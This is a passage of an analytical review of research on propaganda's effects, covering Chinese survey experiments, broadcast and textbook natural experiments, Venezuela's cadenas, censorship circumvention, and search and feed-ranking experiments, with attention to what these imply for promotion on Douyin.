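The two poverty headlines differed in subject as well as tone. The first announced a major national achievement, while the second covered an obscure subject and might have failed in any style. But Zhang and Liu found similar results for articles on corruption and the Winter Olympics. Short videos may do better than the written headlines they tested, because videos play before viewers have decided to watch them.

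Participants then read a randomly assigned article. Neither serious nor soft articles about corruption or the Winter Olympics made them feel warmer towards the government. For the corruption articles, the margin of error was about 3.5 points on the warmth scale, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

Zhang and Liu go further and claim that softer content can hurt the government's message. They estimated how warmly people felt towards the United States during the Winter Olympics, when they say official coverage aimed to criticise it. After they accounted for which articles people would have chosen, estimated warmth was 33.8 out of 100 with the most serious mix of articles and 40.6 with the most entertaining. They call this difference statistically significant, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap. If the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about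 one time in ten. Their evidence that soft headlines lose serious readers is much stronger than their evidence that this changes opinions.

### When people have heard it all before

If an experiment finds no effect, the propaganda may not work, or people may have absorbed its message years ago, in which case hearing it once more should change little. Researchers often call the second possibility pretreatment or saturation.

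Two versions of a paper on foreign aid show how difficult it is to tell these possibilities apart. The April 2026 version, *Framing Foreign Aid* (Shen and Huang 2026), reported a survey experiment with 2,959 Chinese internet users. (These are not the Shen and the Huang discussed above.) Participants read messages adapted from *People's Daily* that presented China's aid as good for its economy, its international standing or people in need. All the messages appeared to increase support for aid, but none of the effects was statistically significant. Shen and Huang attributed this to participants' long exposure to similar messages. They argued that support still had room to rise, since it averaged about 7.2 out of 10.

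Two months later, a revised version replaced this finding. *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid* (Shen and Huang, 2026) used the same preregistered survey, now with 2,954 participants, and reported that messages about economic benefits, competition with other powers and praise from foreigners did increase support. The humanitarian message had a weaker effect that was not consistently significant.

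A change in method probably explains much of the difference. The original analysis estimated the effect of each message separately depending on whether it named *People's Daily* as its source. This split the sample into fourteen groups of about 210 people, too few to detect an effect much smaller than 0.2 SD. The revised analysis combined the versions with and without the source, which doubled the size of the groups. On this reading, the original result shows only that any effect was too small for that analysis to detect.

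Shen and Huang still argue for saturation because, as the theory predicts, the messages had the largest effect on people who had seen little or no news about foreign aid. But the April version compared people who never saw such news with people who saw it every day, and those two groups together made up only about 3% of the sample. People also reported their own exposure, and those who rarely see news about aid may differ in other ways, such as caring less about the subject and so having weaker opinions.

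Assigned propaganda had a detectable average effect in all but one of Shen's surveys of choosers and avoiders. The exception used an article about the Clean Plate Campaign against food waste, which had been running on and off since 2013. Shen suggests that people were exhausted by the campaign, but the null result could also mean that they had already accepted its message.

The experiments on new topics fit the saturation theory too. Fisman and colleagues found large effects on a law that had only just become controversial, and Yang and Zhu's messages changed preferences about a policy that was only weeks old. Zhang and Liu's articles about corruption, the target of a long-running campaign, did not make people feel warmer towards the government. But these studies also differ in what they showed people and what they measured, so the comparison is only suggestive.

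The saturation explanation makes three predictions that could be tested. People who have seen less propaganda should start with lower support, they should respond more strongly to a new message, and support should eventually fall if the messages stop. The foreign aid survey fits the first two predictions, since people who saw more news about aid supported it more before the experiment. A single-message experiment can't test the third.

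### What people are willing to tell a survey

All these studies rely on people in China answering political questions or writing political comments. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick investigated how honest such answers are. More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at between 50% and 70%. The researchers regard even this as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list method to protect them.

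Other researchers think falsification is less common. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang argue in *Making the List* that list experiments can underestimate trust in the government, because people tend to undercount when a list is longer. Shen cites their article and several others as evidence that fear distorts Chinese surveys less than people once thought. Researchers still disagree about the size of the problem, but a gap of 20 to 40 points is far larger than any effect in the experiments described here.

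Random assignment puts equally cautious people in each group, as Shen points out, but it can't rule out caution that the propaganda itself causes. A reader who has just received an official article may suspect that the survey is checking her loyalty. People who avoid propaganda may have more criticism to hide, so they could show the largest rise in stated support without changing their minds. Shen found that avoiders did not report consistently worse moods than choosers and did not give uniformly positive answers. Both findings make extreme fear less likely, but they are also consistent with respondents simply being tactful.

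Some results are hard to explain by caution alone. Yang and Zhu's participants did not rate the government higher after reading official messages, and one group rated it lower. Mattingly and Yao's videos increased hostility to foreigners without improving opinions of the government's performance. People who were simply trying to sound loyal would not respond this way. The critical clips in Fisman and colleagues' experiment led more people to send criticism to the parliament, but this need not reflect a change of mind, because hearing somebody else criticise the law may have made criticism seem safer.

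Falsification can also hide persuasion. Suppose 90% of people say they support the government but only 60% mean it. If propaganda wins over a third of the secret critics, sincere support rises to 70%, while the survey still shows 90%. The fact that government ratings didn't move is therefore weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks.

A list experiment could in principle detect such a change, but only with a very large sample. It needs two groups to estimate sincere support among people who saw the propaganda and two more for people who didn't. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference in support would be almost 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 26,000 people in total.

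Yang and Zhu argue that the distinction matters less because a government may have all it needs if propaganda makes people say the right thing and stay at home. That is a good argument about whether the regime will survive, but it doesn't address whether promotion makes people adopt the approved values, since frightened people might drop them as soon as the danger passed.

The participants are also unusual in other ways. About 80% of Shen's participants were 30 or younger, and those in the foreign aid survey were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. Zhang and Liu's second wave was closer to the national average, and about 60% of it had less than a high-school education. But all the participants had agreed to take a survey, and some researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. These exclusions would have removed inattentive viewers,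 who may be more typical of Douyin users.

### From one clip to a daily feed

The effect of a single clip could be larger or smaller than the effect of daily promotion. It would be larger if most users swipe past such clips. For example, if a clip lowers critical comments by 4.8 points among people who watch it, but only one user in ten watches, the average effect across all users is about half a point.

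The effects of daily exposure could also build up. In a hypothetical example, people watch one clip a day and each clip raises their support by 2 points. If half of the accumulated effect fades each day, their support eventually settles about 4 points higher, measured just after a clip. If only a tenth fades each day, it settles 20 points higher. An experiment that measures support only once, right after the first clip, would find a 2-point increase in both cases.

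Follow-up surveys could distinguish between these cases, but few of the studies have useful ones. Pan, Shao and Xu measured effects up to two days later, and Mattingly and Yao up to a week. Fisman and colleagues followed up after six months but reached few people. Even with a precise estimate of how quickly the effect of one clip fades, we still wouldn't know whether the hundredth clip works as well as the first. Repetition could make the message more familiar and believable, or it could bore viewers.

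Single-message experiments are better at showing which opinions can change and in whom. They give reasonable evidence that state messages can shift views on a particular policy or feelings about foreigners, at least for a few days, and can discourage people from speaking up. They give much less evidence that one more message improves people's opinion of the government.

These experiments measure the effect of an extra message on people who have seen official media all their lives. The control group has seen it too, so if years of exposure have raised support for the government by 20 points, both groups start 20 points higher and the experiment can't detect the increase. To measure that long-term effect, researchers need to compare people whose exposure has differed for years, or study what happens when people gain access to other sources.

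## Broadcasts, textbooks and open internet access: effects of long exposure

Researchers cannot randomly assign citizens to ten years of propaganda, but exposure sometimes varies by chance in a similar way. A hill may block a television signal from one village but not the next, or a government may introduce new textbooks in some provinces years before others.

### New textbooks, one province at a time

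Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school textbooks in a reform that the government explicitly intended to shape young people's ideology. Provinces switched in different years, so students of the same age learned different lessons depending on where they lived. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used these differences in timing to measure the new textbooks' effects in *Curriculum and ideology*.

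Economists call the method difference-in-differences. In an invented example, trust in the government rises from 6.0 to 6.5 out of 10 between one year group and the next in a province that has just switched to the new books, and from 6.2 to 6.4 in a province that hasn't. The second province's rise of 0.2 is used as an estimate of what would have happened in the first without the new books, so their estimated effect is the remaining 0.3. This is right only if trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both provinces.

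Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum had a higher opinion of China's system of government, viewed democracy differently and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on their behaviour was mixed. The students answered after leaving school, so the effect had outlasted the lessons.

Both groups had used state-approved textbooks throughout their schooling, and a change in the content still made a difference. This counts against the idea that Chinese audiences are too saturated with official messaging for new messaging to affect them. But the finding may not apply to Douyin, because students have to attend lessons and learn the material for exams, which Douyin users don't.

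The exam is also the main reason to doubt the result. Students get into Peking University by scoring extremely well on the college entrance exam, which changed along with the books. They are probably better than almost anyone at remembering approved answers, and some may have repeated them in the survey without believing them. Teenagers who paid less attention in class may have absorbed much less.

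### Signals that some places could not receive

In 1999 NTV was the only national television channel in Russia that was independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. NTV had inherited much of its network from a Soviet educational channel, so where its signal reached had little to do with local politics. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared that year's parliamentary election results in areas with and without the signal.

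Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some people seem to have lost enthusiasm for the government without finding an alternative they liked.

These are large effects for a single channel. The government's party, Unity, was only about three months old, so most voters probably had no settled opinion of it. The main weakness of the result is that places with good reception may have differed politically in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Their survey data partly address this concern, because people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

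Germany provides a better check on this kind of problem because control of its radio changed hands. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that when the Weimar government introduced political news favourable to itself, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and put pro-Nazi material on air. By the election of 5 March, access to radio was increasing support for the Nazis instead. If areas with good reception had just been less sympathetic to the Nazis, their difference from other areas should not have reversed in five weeks.

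Much else happened in those weeks, including a wave of arrests and street violence. These events could explain the reversal only if they affected places with good reception differently from other places.

Once the Nazis were in power, their radio propaganda encouraged anti-Semitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and reduced support for Nazi policies where it had been weak.

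Access to Russian television was similarly split in Ukraine in 2014. Signals crossed the border, but because of the terrain some settlements received them well while their neighbours got nothing. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) used this variation to study the presidential and parliamentary elections held after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. Survey answers suggested that it had changed people's attitudes rather than only bringing existing supporters to the polls.

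That average combines opposite reactions. Peisakhin and Rozenas explain that people in places that had previously voted for pro-Russian candidates were more likely to be swayed, while those who had disliked Russia were either unaffected or pushed further away. The overall effect was positive because the border region had long leaned towards Russia.

The same broadcasts could appear to succeed in one region and fail in another, depending on the share of viewers who are sympathetic. Suppose a channel raises support for its side by 10 points among sympathetic viewers and lowers it by 5 points among hostile ones. In a region where 70% are sympathetic, support rises by 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 points. Where only 30% are sympathetic, it falls by half a point.

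The Ukrainian comparison has its own weaknesses. Villages a few kilometres apart may differ in their ties to Russia, and the two researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. The elections also took place during an armed conflict, when people had unusually strong reasons to follow political news.

### The president on every channel

In Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, the government could order every broadcast channel to drop its programme and carry an official one live, known as a *cadena* (chain). The cadena is the closest older equivalent of mandated promotion, because private companies had to give the state their best position and viewers had not asked to see the content. By one count, there were 1,731 cadenas between 1999 and June 2008, lasting more than 1,000 hours in total.

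In *The Limits of Propaganda*, Knight and Tribin (2017) used television ratings from four large cities in 2006 and 2007 to find out who kept watching when a cadena began. The government did not announce cadenas in advance, and they could start at almost any hour and last from a few minutes to more than four hours. Viewers therefore couldn't plan around them, so people watching just before one began had chosen their channel for other reasons.

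Two of the channels, Globovisión and RCTV, backed the opposition, while Televen and Venevisión were moderate and VTV belonged to the state. In a separate 2007 survey, about half of opposition voters named one of the two opposition channels as their main source of news, and only 2% named VTV. Among Chávez's voters, 16% named an opposition channel and 23% named VTV.

Knight and Tribin compared each cadena's rating with that of the programme it replaced. Their averages are in logarithms, which convert to these typical changes in audience:

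| Channel | Leaning | Cadena replaced news | Cadena replaced entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globovisión | Opposition | −33% | −19%* |
| RCTV | Opposition | −15% | −3% |
| Televen | Moderate | −7% | −9% |
| Venevisión | Moderate | +9% | −3% |
| VTV | State | +22% | +47% |

*Globovisión showed little entertainment, so this figure is very uncertain.

Opposition news viewers left in the largest numbers, as expected if people dislike hearing from the other side. Knight and Tribin describe the drop on private channels as 45 percentage points larger than on VTV, but this treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage. The correct figure is a drop of about 36% relative to VTV's audience, and a good part of that gap came from VTV gaining viewers. Some Chávez supporters may have turned on the television to watch him, though cadenas were also most common in the evening, when audiences grow anyway.

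The last column is more relevant to video apps. RCTV supported the opposition, yet it kept nearly all of its audience when a cadena interrupted entertainment. Most people watching a soap opera seem to have waited for it to resume. Growing evening audiences could hide some departures, but the contrast with news suggests that official content loses fewer viewers when it interrupts something they weren't watching for political reasons.

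Private channels lost viewers relative to VTV when a cadena followed the news, but they gained about as many when ordinary entertainment followed it. This casts some doubt on the political explanation, because the audiences for private and state news may differ in ways unrelated to Chávez. Knight and Tribin reply that viewers of opposition and moderate channels reacted alike to entertainment but differently to cadenas.

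The size of the audience loss also depended on the cadena's subject, which supports them. Relative to VTV, private channels lost about 65% of their news audience during cadenas about the delivery of public goods and services. Many of these cadenas showed Chávez making promises to core voters. The loss was about 53% during cadenas about elections but only 23% during reports on the country's progress, perhaps because opposition viewers found those reports useful.

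### Where the viewers went

Every broadcast channel carried the cadenas, so viewers who wanted to avoid one had to switch off or change to cable, which was exempt at the time. In May 2007 the government declined to renew RCTV's broadcasting licence, and in July the station came back on cable. Knight and Tribin found that its cable ratings rose by 69% during cadenas, and by 171% when RCTV was showing news.

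During cadenas, private channels also lost more viewers in homes with cable than in homes without it. This evidence is weaker, because the difference was only borderline statistically significant and came mainly from moderate channels, whereas the researchers' model had predicted it for opposition channels. Homes with cable were probably also richer and more hostile to Chávez, so they might have watched fewer cadenas even without an alternative. Either way, people who couldn't afford cable had fewer ways to avoid cadenas. In a column for VoxEU, the two researchers pointed out that propaganda could therefore reach and influence the poor disproportionately.

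To measure how much exposure people avoided, Knight and Tribin fitted a model of viewing habits to the ratings. They estimated that 9.8% of opposition supporters were watching during a typical cadena, and that 22.5% would have been if nobody had been able to change channels or switch off. For government supporters, the two figures were almost the same (20.4% and 21.4%).

Ratings don't measure beliefs, so Knight and Tribin borrowed a persuasion rate of 13% from research in other countries. At that rate, cadenas would persuade 1.3% of opposition supporters, compared with 2.9% if viewers couldn't avoid them. In Caracas, where the opposition had about 45% of the vote, the government would gain 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.3. These figures show how much avoidance could matter, but they aren't evidence that cadenas persuaded anyone.

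These figures also describe the audience of a single cadena, and the ratings data contain 229 cadenas in two years. If each opposition supporter had an independent 9.8% chance of watching any given cadena, 87% would have seen at least part of one after twenty cadenas, or about nine weeks. Without avoidance, the figure would be 99%. The real figures are lower, since some people never watch television and others avoid every cadena. Still, avoidance more than halved how often opposition supporters watched, but it may not have kept many of them away altogether.

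A cadena may have helped the government even when viewers switched it off, because it could reduce the audience for opposition news after it ended. In the model, some of these viewers did not return when normal programmes resumed, so the opposition channels' audiences stayed smaller for several programmes afterwards.

The closing of RCTV had a less welcome result for Chávez. A pro-government channel took over its frequency overnight, but Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, found that viewing of the replacement fell while Globovisión's audience grew. Using election results, they also found that support for Chávez then dropped in places that could receive Globovisión, compared with places that couldn't. Globovisión broadcast mainly to big cities, which might have been turning against Chávez anyway. But the finding fits the ratings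 data, in which viewers who lost one opposition channel looked for another.

Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, continued the cadenas, apparently with less and less effect. According to Caracas Chronicles' *How Chavismo Stopped Connecting* (2019), the media scholar Andrés Cañizalez found that their influence was falling rapidly. By then Venezuelans could compare official promises with a collapsed economy.

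### Lacking access and lacking demand

Venezuelans with cable had access to another channel and watched it. China blocks many foreign news sites, and although software for getting around the block costs little, only a few per cent of Chinese internet users regularly pay for it. The rest may lack access and would read foreign news if they could, or they may lack demand and wouldn't read it even if it were free.

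Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an 18-month experiment to separate the two. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used such software. Of the rest, they gave a random two-thirds a free subscription to a fast, reliable tool. They also sent a random two-thirds of each group encouragement to visit foreign news sites, so some students were encouraged to visit the sites but had no tool for reaching them.

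Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Active users of the tool spent their time on Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign outlets and how differently they covered sensitive events. This had little effect on their reading. For the next two, Chen and Yang gave them four quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, up to $10 in total. Students who had activated the tool were soon spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

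The encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, encouragement increased reading by an average of 3.4 minutes a week across all the students who had received the tool, including those who never switched it on. When the Panama Papers revealed the offshore holdings of politicians around the world, encouraged students more than doubled their reading for the week. At the end of the experiment, 23% of them paid to renew their subscriptions.

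Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Students encouraged to read it came to rate it as more informative and trustworthy, and would pay about a third more for uncensored access. Habit could also explain why they kept reading. Fear seems less likely to explain their earlier lack of interest, since a few dollars was enough to get them reading, and most students had used the tool to visit pornographic sites despite knowing that it logged their browsing.

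The experiment may understate demand because it excluded students who had already paid for access, leaving only those who had so far chosen not to. The excluded students made up 22% of participants at the more selective university.

### What a few minutes a week changed

Thirteen months after the last quiz, Chen and Yang surveyed the students again. Those who had received both the tool and the encouragement differed from the others on many questions:

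| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Questions on recent censored news (out of 7) | 0.9 more correct |
| Trust in the central government (0–10) | 1.6 points lower |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic performance (0–10) | 1.3 points lower |
| Forecast of China's growth in 2017 | 5.9%, compared with 6.8% |
| Plan to apply to a foreign graduate school | 13.5 percentage points higher, from 21.1% |
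| Taking part in protests | No detectable change |

Across all outcomes, the typical encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile of participants to the 55th, or about 0.2 SD if scores follow a bell curve. The median persuasion rate was 44.8% among students whom the treatment led to use the tool actively. Chen and Yang report that this is higher than the rate for the new textbooks among similar students, but lower than the roughly 65% that Enikolopov and colleagues found for NTV's effect on the government party's vote.

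New information did not make the students more accurate about everything. They predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, but it closed at 3,307. They also became less accurate about American growth, which they overestimated.

About a quarter of the original participants had dropped out by the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. Students who received encouragement without the tool answered much like the control group, so students weren't simply learning from the newsletters what the researchers wanted to hear. Caution about criticising the government doesn't seem to have distorted the answers much. When asked directly, 68.9% of students said they did not completely trust the central government, and the figure was 69.7% in a list experiment. But that comparison has a margin of error of about 8 points, and it was made at the start of the study, among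 students at universities where open criticism may have been more acceptable than elsewhere.

The larger problem is that the results may not apply beyond elite students in two unusually eventful years. Chen and Yang argue that the effects on other people could be weaker or stronger, because such students are more curious than most people but also knew more to begin with and benefited more from the existing system.

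The experiment also measured the effect of gaining a critical source, not the effect of seeing less official content. Encouraged students knew as much as before about events that the domestic media covered, so they seem to have added the *New York Times* to their usual news. Their opinions may have changed because of facts they had never seen, the newspaper's slant, or the discovery that their usual sources had left things out.

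Prior attitudes had a different effect here than in Ukraine or Germany. The students who thought best of the government at the start moved furthest against it. One reason could be that someone who already gives the government 1 out of 10 can't go much lower. Another possible reason is that people are more open to unwelcome information before they have learned to argue with it. Many of the students were reading about these events for the first time, whereas Ukrainians near the border had known the Russian view for years and had taken sides.

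Little of what the students learned spread to others. Students were 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if a roommate who read foreign news knew about it. Chen and Yang used this estimate in a simple model of a student population and found that giving many more students free access would leave most of them uninformed. If everyone were also encouraged to read foreign news, nearly all of them would eventually be informed. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long thought of censorship only as a matter of supply.

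### From a channel to a feed

A Douyin user who tires of official clips is in much the same position as a Venezuelan without cable. She can open another Chinese app, but it follows the same promotion rules. Her equivalent of cable is software that bypasses the block on foreign sites, and she is unlikely to look for it unless she notices that something is missing.

Cadenas, which were mandatory government broadcasts, were obvious to viewers, and some acts of censorship are just as obvious. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts reported in 2018 that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users obtained circumvention tools to get back to it, and some then visited other blocked sites for the first time. When a feed moves official clips up a few places, nothing shows users that the clips are being promoted, so they may never look for a way around it.

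Swiping past an unwanted clip is also much easier than avoiding a cadena, since a Douyin user sees something else a second later, while a Venezuelan who switched off gave up the evening's television. People probably skip far more individual clips than they would cadenas, but they have less reason to leave the app, so the platform can try a different clip a few minutes later.

Personalisation could change the effect of promotion most. Everyone in a Ukrainian village with good reception got the same Russian programmes, including people they alienated. A feed can learn from swipes which users dislike official content and show it mainly to the others. In the hypothetical region where 30% of viewers are sympathetic, a broadcast to everyone lowers support by half a point, while a feed that reached only the sympathetic viewers would raise it by 3 points. But if people with little prior interest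 are the easiest to influence, as Shen's surveys of propaganda readers suggest, a feed that stops showing them official content would lose its most persuadable audience.

None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking. NTV, the new textbooks and the uncensored internet all gave people material that others did not have, while ranking changes the order of material that is already there. Over several years, though, that order could affect what people look for as well as what they believe. The Beijing students ignored foreign news until they were paid to try it, and then many went on reading. A feed that always puts agreeable, approved material first may never give its users a reason to try anything else, even if it doesn't improve their opinion of the government.

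## Experiments on copied feeds and search pages

To measure the effect of placement alone, researchers can build an imitation of a platform and control what appears on it and in what order. Unlike outside auditors of Douyin, they then know exactly what each person saw, and they can randomly assign people to different versions.

### A copy of TikTok

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (*Foreign influencer operations*, 2026) built a working copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. They filled it with real TikTok videos. Some came from Chinese state media, such as the broadcaster CGTN, and were labeled as such. Others came from pro-China influencers, who have no declared tie to the government but post flattering videos about Chinese cities, technology or food. The rest were nature clips and popular entertainment.

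A random fifth of participants had to watch whatever came up. The others could swipe past anything, and the researchers mixed their China videos with entertainment. In both cases, a comparison group saw no videos about China. Everyone then rated China on a four-point scale, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and answered further questions. The table shows the average effect of being assigned to each kind of video:

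| Outcome | Influencers, forced | Influencers, free choice | State media, forced | State media, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability towards China (four-point scale) | +0.17 | +0.21 | −0.09* | −0.09 |
| View of China's economy (SD) | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.07* | 0.00* |
| View of its political system (SD) | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.10* | 0.00* |
| View of its culture (SD) | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.05* | −0.03* |
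| Feeling upset (five-point scale) | +0.05* | +0.02* | +0.44 | +0.26 |

*Not statistically significant.

A rise of 0.21 is what would happen if about one person in five moved up a step and nobody moved down.

Incerti and colleagues also give the results per minute watched. Favourability rose by about 0.1 for each extra minute of influencer videos and fell by 0.05 for each minute of state media. These figures are essentially the free-choice effects divided by average viewing time, which must have been about two minutes. They don't show that the effect keeps growing at that rate. People in the forced group watched influencer videos for about twice as long as those in the free-choice group, but their opinion of China rose no more.

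Neither kind of video changed how many people clicked through to an Amnesty International petition commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen killings and condemning the Chinese government. This was a demanding test of behaviour, since viewers could come to admire Chinese trains and still condemn the killings.

People watched 27% of the average state media clip and 28% of the average influencer clip, although the researchers had expected them to skip state media more. They watched only 20% of the average entertainment clip. On the real TikTok, influencer videos were about twice as likely as state media videos to reach 2.5 million views. State media's smaller audience there may result partly from distribution as well as taste, although the researchers favoured widely viewed videos when choosing their sample. In the copied app, state clips held people's attention but made them more upset and less favourable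 to China, so an algorithm that ranks by viewing time would score the clips well despite these effects.

### Messenger, message and placement

Viewers may have trusted the influencers more because their videos carried no state label, but the two sets of videos also differed in content. Incerti and colleagues counted an account as a pro-China influencer only if it showed China in a good light, and did not apply that test to state media. The influencers' most effective videos featured electric cars, fast trains and modern cities. Many of the state clips with the worst results attacked American policy or showed Chinese troops marching in Moscow, and an American might resent such clips no matter who posted them. The clip with the worst estimate showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road, so the estimates for single clips deserve little weight.

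To separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message, researchers would have to post the same clip under a state account and an influencer's account. Incerti and colleagues chose instead to keep the videos as they were on TikTok. They did find no significant difference between Chinese influencers and American or European ones, so viewers don't seem to have needed a messenger from a culture like their own.

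Like the studies of television and textbooks, the experiment tested adding material rather than reordering it. People in the comparison group could not have found a video about China however long they scrolled. On a real platform, promotion might move such a video from thousandth place to tenth, which has the same effect as adding it for someone who watches twenty clips. Moving a clip from fifteenth place to fifth would change much less, because the same person would have reached it anyway. The measured effects are therefore probably near the upper limit of what ranking the same videos higher could do in four minutes. A more direct test of ranking would give everyone the same few hundred videos and vary only how early the ones about China appear.

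### Why state media did better in nineteen countries

Chinese state media had been far more persuasive in an earlier experiment by Mattingly, Incerti and four colleagues. In 2022 they surveyed 6,276 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Mexico and Britain but not the United States. The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), written by a member of the team, describes the design. One group watched two Chinese government videos promoting China's political or economic system, and another watched two American equivalents. A third group watched one of each, and a fourth watched two nature videos.

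Among participants who saw only nature videos, 16% preferred China's political model to America's, compared with 54% of those who saw two Chinese videos. For China's economic model, the shares were 30% and 58%. The political result implies a persuasion rate of about 45%, since 84 of every 100 people did not already prefer China's model and the videos persuaded 38 of them. That is close to the median rate in Chen and Yang's experiment with Beijing students, but these participants answered right after watching, while Chen and Yang waited over a year before their final survey.

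State media did no better on the copied TikTok when people had to watch it, so freedom to skip doesn't explain its failure there. The audience may explain some of it, since Americans were judging a rival to their own country, while people in Kenya or Peru were comparing two foreign ones. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, notes that Europeans and North Americans were far less likely to favour China even after seeing its videos. Many participants also knew little about China, and opinions based on so little information are probably easy to change. In the group that saw only nature videos, 43% thought China had a democratic political system.

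The questions also differed. When people have to choose between two models, a small change in opinion can make someone near the middle switch sides, so the percentages can shift a lot.

Content is probably the larger reason. The 2022 videos praised China's record on poverty, infrastructure and responsive government. Influencers on the copied TikTok also praised China's economy, and Americans responded favorably to them. They did not respond favorably to a broader sample of state media's TikTok videos, which included military parades and complaints about tariffs. Researchers could test this explanation by showing Americans the 2022 videos.

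In both experiments, people saw official content that they might never have chosen. Incerti and colleagues cite work by Naoki Egami and others, who found that CGTN was most persuasive among the people least likely to watch it. Shen found the same pattern among Chinese readers of propaganda.

### The order of search results

Search experiments come closer to testing ranking alone, because all participants can have access to the same pages. The best known are the five that Epstein and Robertson ran with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, reported in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact* (2015). The American participants used a mock search engine called Kadoodle to research the 2010 candidates for Australian prime minister. According to Smithsonian Magazine, everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but for some groups the pages favouring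 one candidate came first in the results.

Epstein and Robertson report that biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, measured as the percentage increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate. If 100 undecided voters are split 50 to 50 and biased results raise one candidate's count to 60, the shift is 20%, although only ten people have switched. If undecided voters make up a tenth of the electorate, the candidate gains one percentage point of the total vote.

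AlgorithmWatch's *Watching the watchers* argues that the headline figures greatly exaggerate the result because they add up the effects of favouring each candidate in turn. It puts the effect for a single candidate at 2–4% in the most realistic study, presumably the Indian one, whose participants were about to vote in a real election. AlgorithmWatch accepts that an effect that small could still decide a close two-party race.

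In the national American experiment, only 8.6% of more than 2,000 participants noticed the bias, and they moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest did, according to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication. Those who noticed may have read more of the results, which would make them more likely both to spot the bias and to be swayed by it, so the finding does not show that awareness makes people more vulnerable.

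Assigning warnings at random gives better evidence. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson, David Lazer and Christo Wilson measured a shift of 39.0% without a warning. A brief alert about the bias reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed one reduced it to 13.8%, about a third of its original size. Only alternating the results for each candidate eliminated it. The alerts also led people to lower-ranked results, so they may have worked as much by changing what people read as by making them sceptical.

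A gentler kind of label marks each result as for or against a proposition. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested such labels on people with strong views about atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms, some of whom saw results biased against their side. The labels led people to click on a wider range of results but did not clearly change their opinions.

Epstein's group has since found large effects with video. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, American voters used an imitation of YouTube that ordered its videos to favour one of two Australian politicians. The number who preferred that politician rose by 51.5%, which would turn an even split into about 76 to 24.

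### Order or exposure

Biased rankings could change minds in two ways. Readers may give more weight to whatever comes first, which psychologists call an order effect. Or they may read more articles on one side because those articles are at the top, which is an exposure effect. Epstein and Robertson's results could come from either, since people who stop after the first page of a biased list have read mostly one side.

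In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of the order of search results. They gave people with mild opinions ten results on a question such as whether zoos should exist, half on each side. They compared three levels of ranking bias across five topics. Most participants changed their opinions after searching, but the level of bias made no detectable difference to the change.

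An exploratory analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they had examined. Those results may have swayed them, though some people may have read more on the side they already leaned towards.

Two later experiments also found little sign that the order of search results alone changes people's opinions. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), participants saw up to ten results in the most or least biased order. The bias helped predict changes in opinion only when people clicked through to the articles. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), participants made several searches on the same debated topic. The level of bias did not affect how their attitudes changed, although some biased arrangements led them to click on more results or look further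 down the page.

If ranking persuades mainly by deciding what people read, it should matter least on a short page, because a curious reader can get through ten links in a few minutes, whatever their order. Douyin shows one video at a time from a supply nobody could exhaust, so ranking largely determines what a user sees, and a clip moved down may never appear. The null results from short search pages are therefore little reason to think ranking is harmless on such an app.

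### How much attention a higher place brings

The Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues fits this account, because a post's position changed how often people picked it but not what they thought of it. If position had made no difference, each of the ten places would have drawn 10% of the choices. First place drew 13.3% and last place 9.0%.

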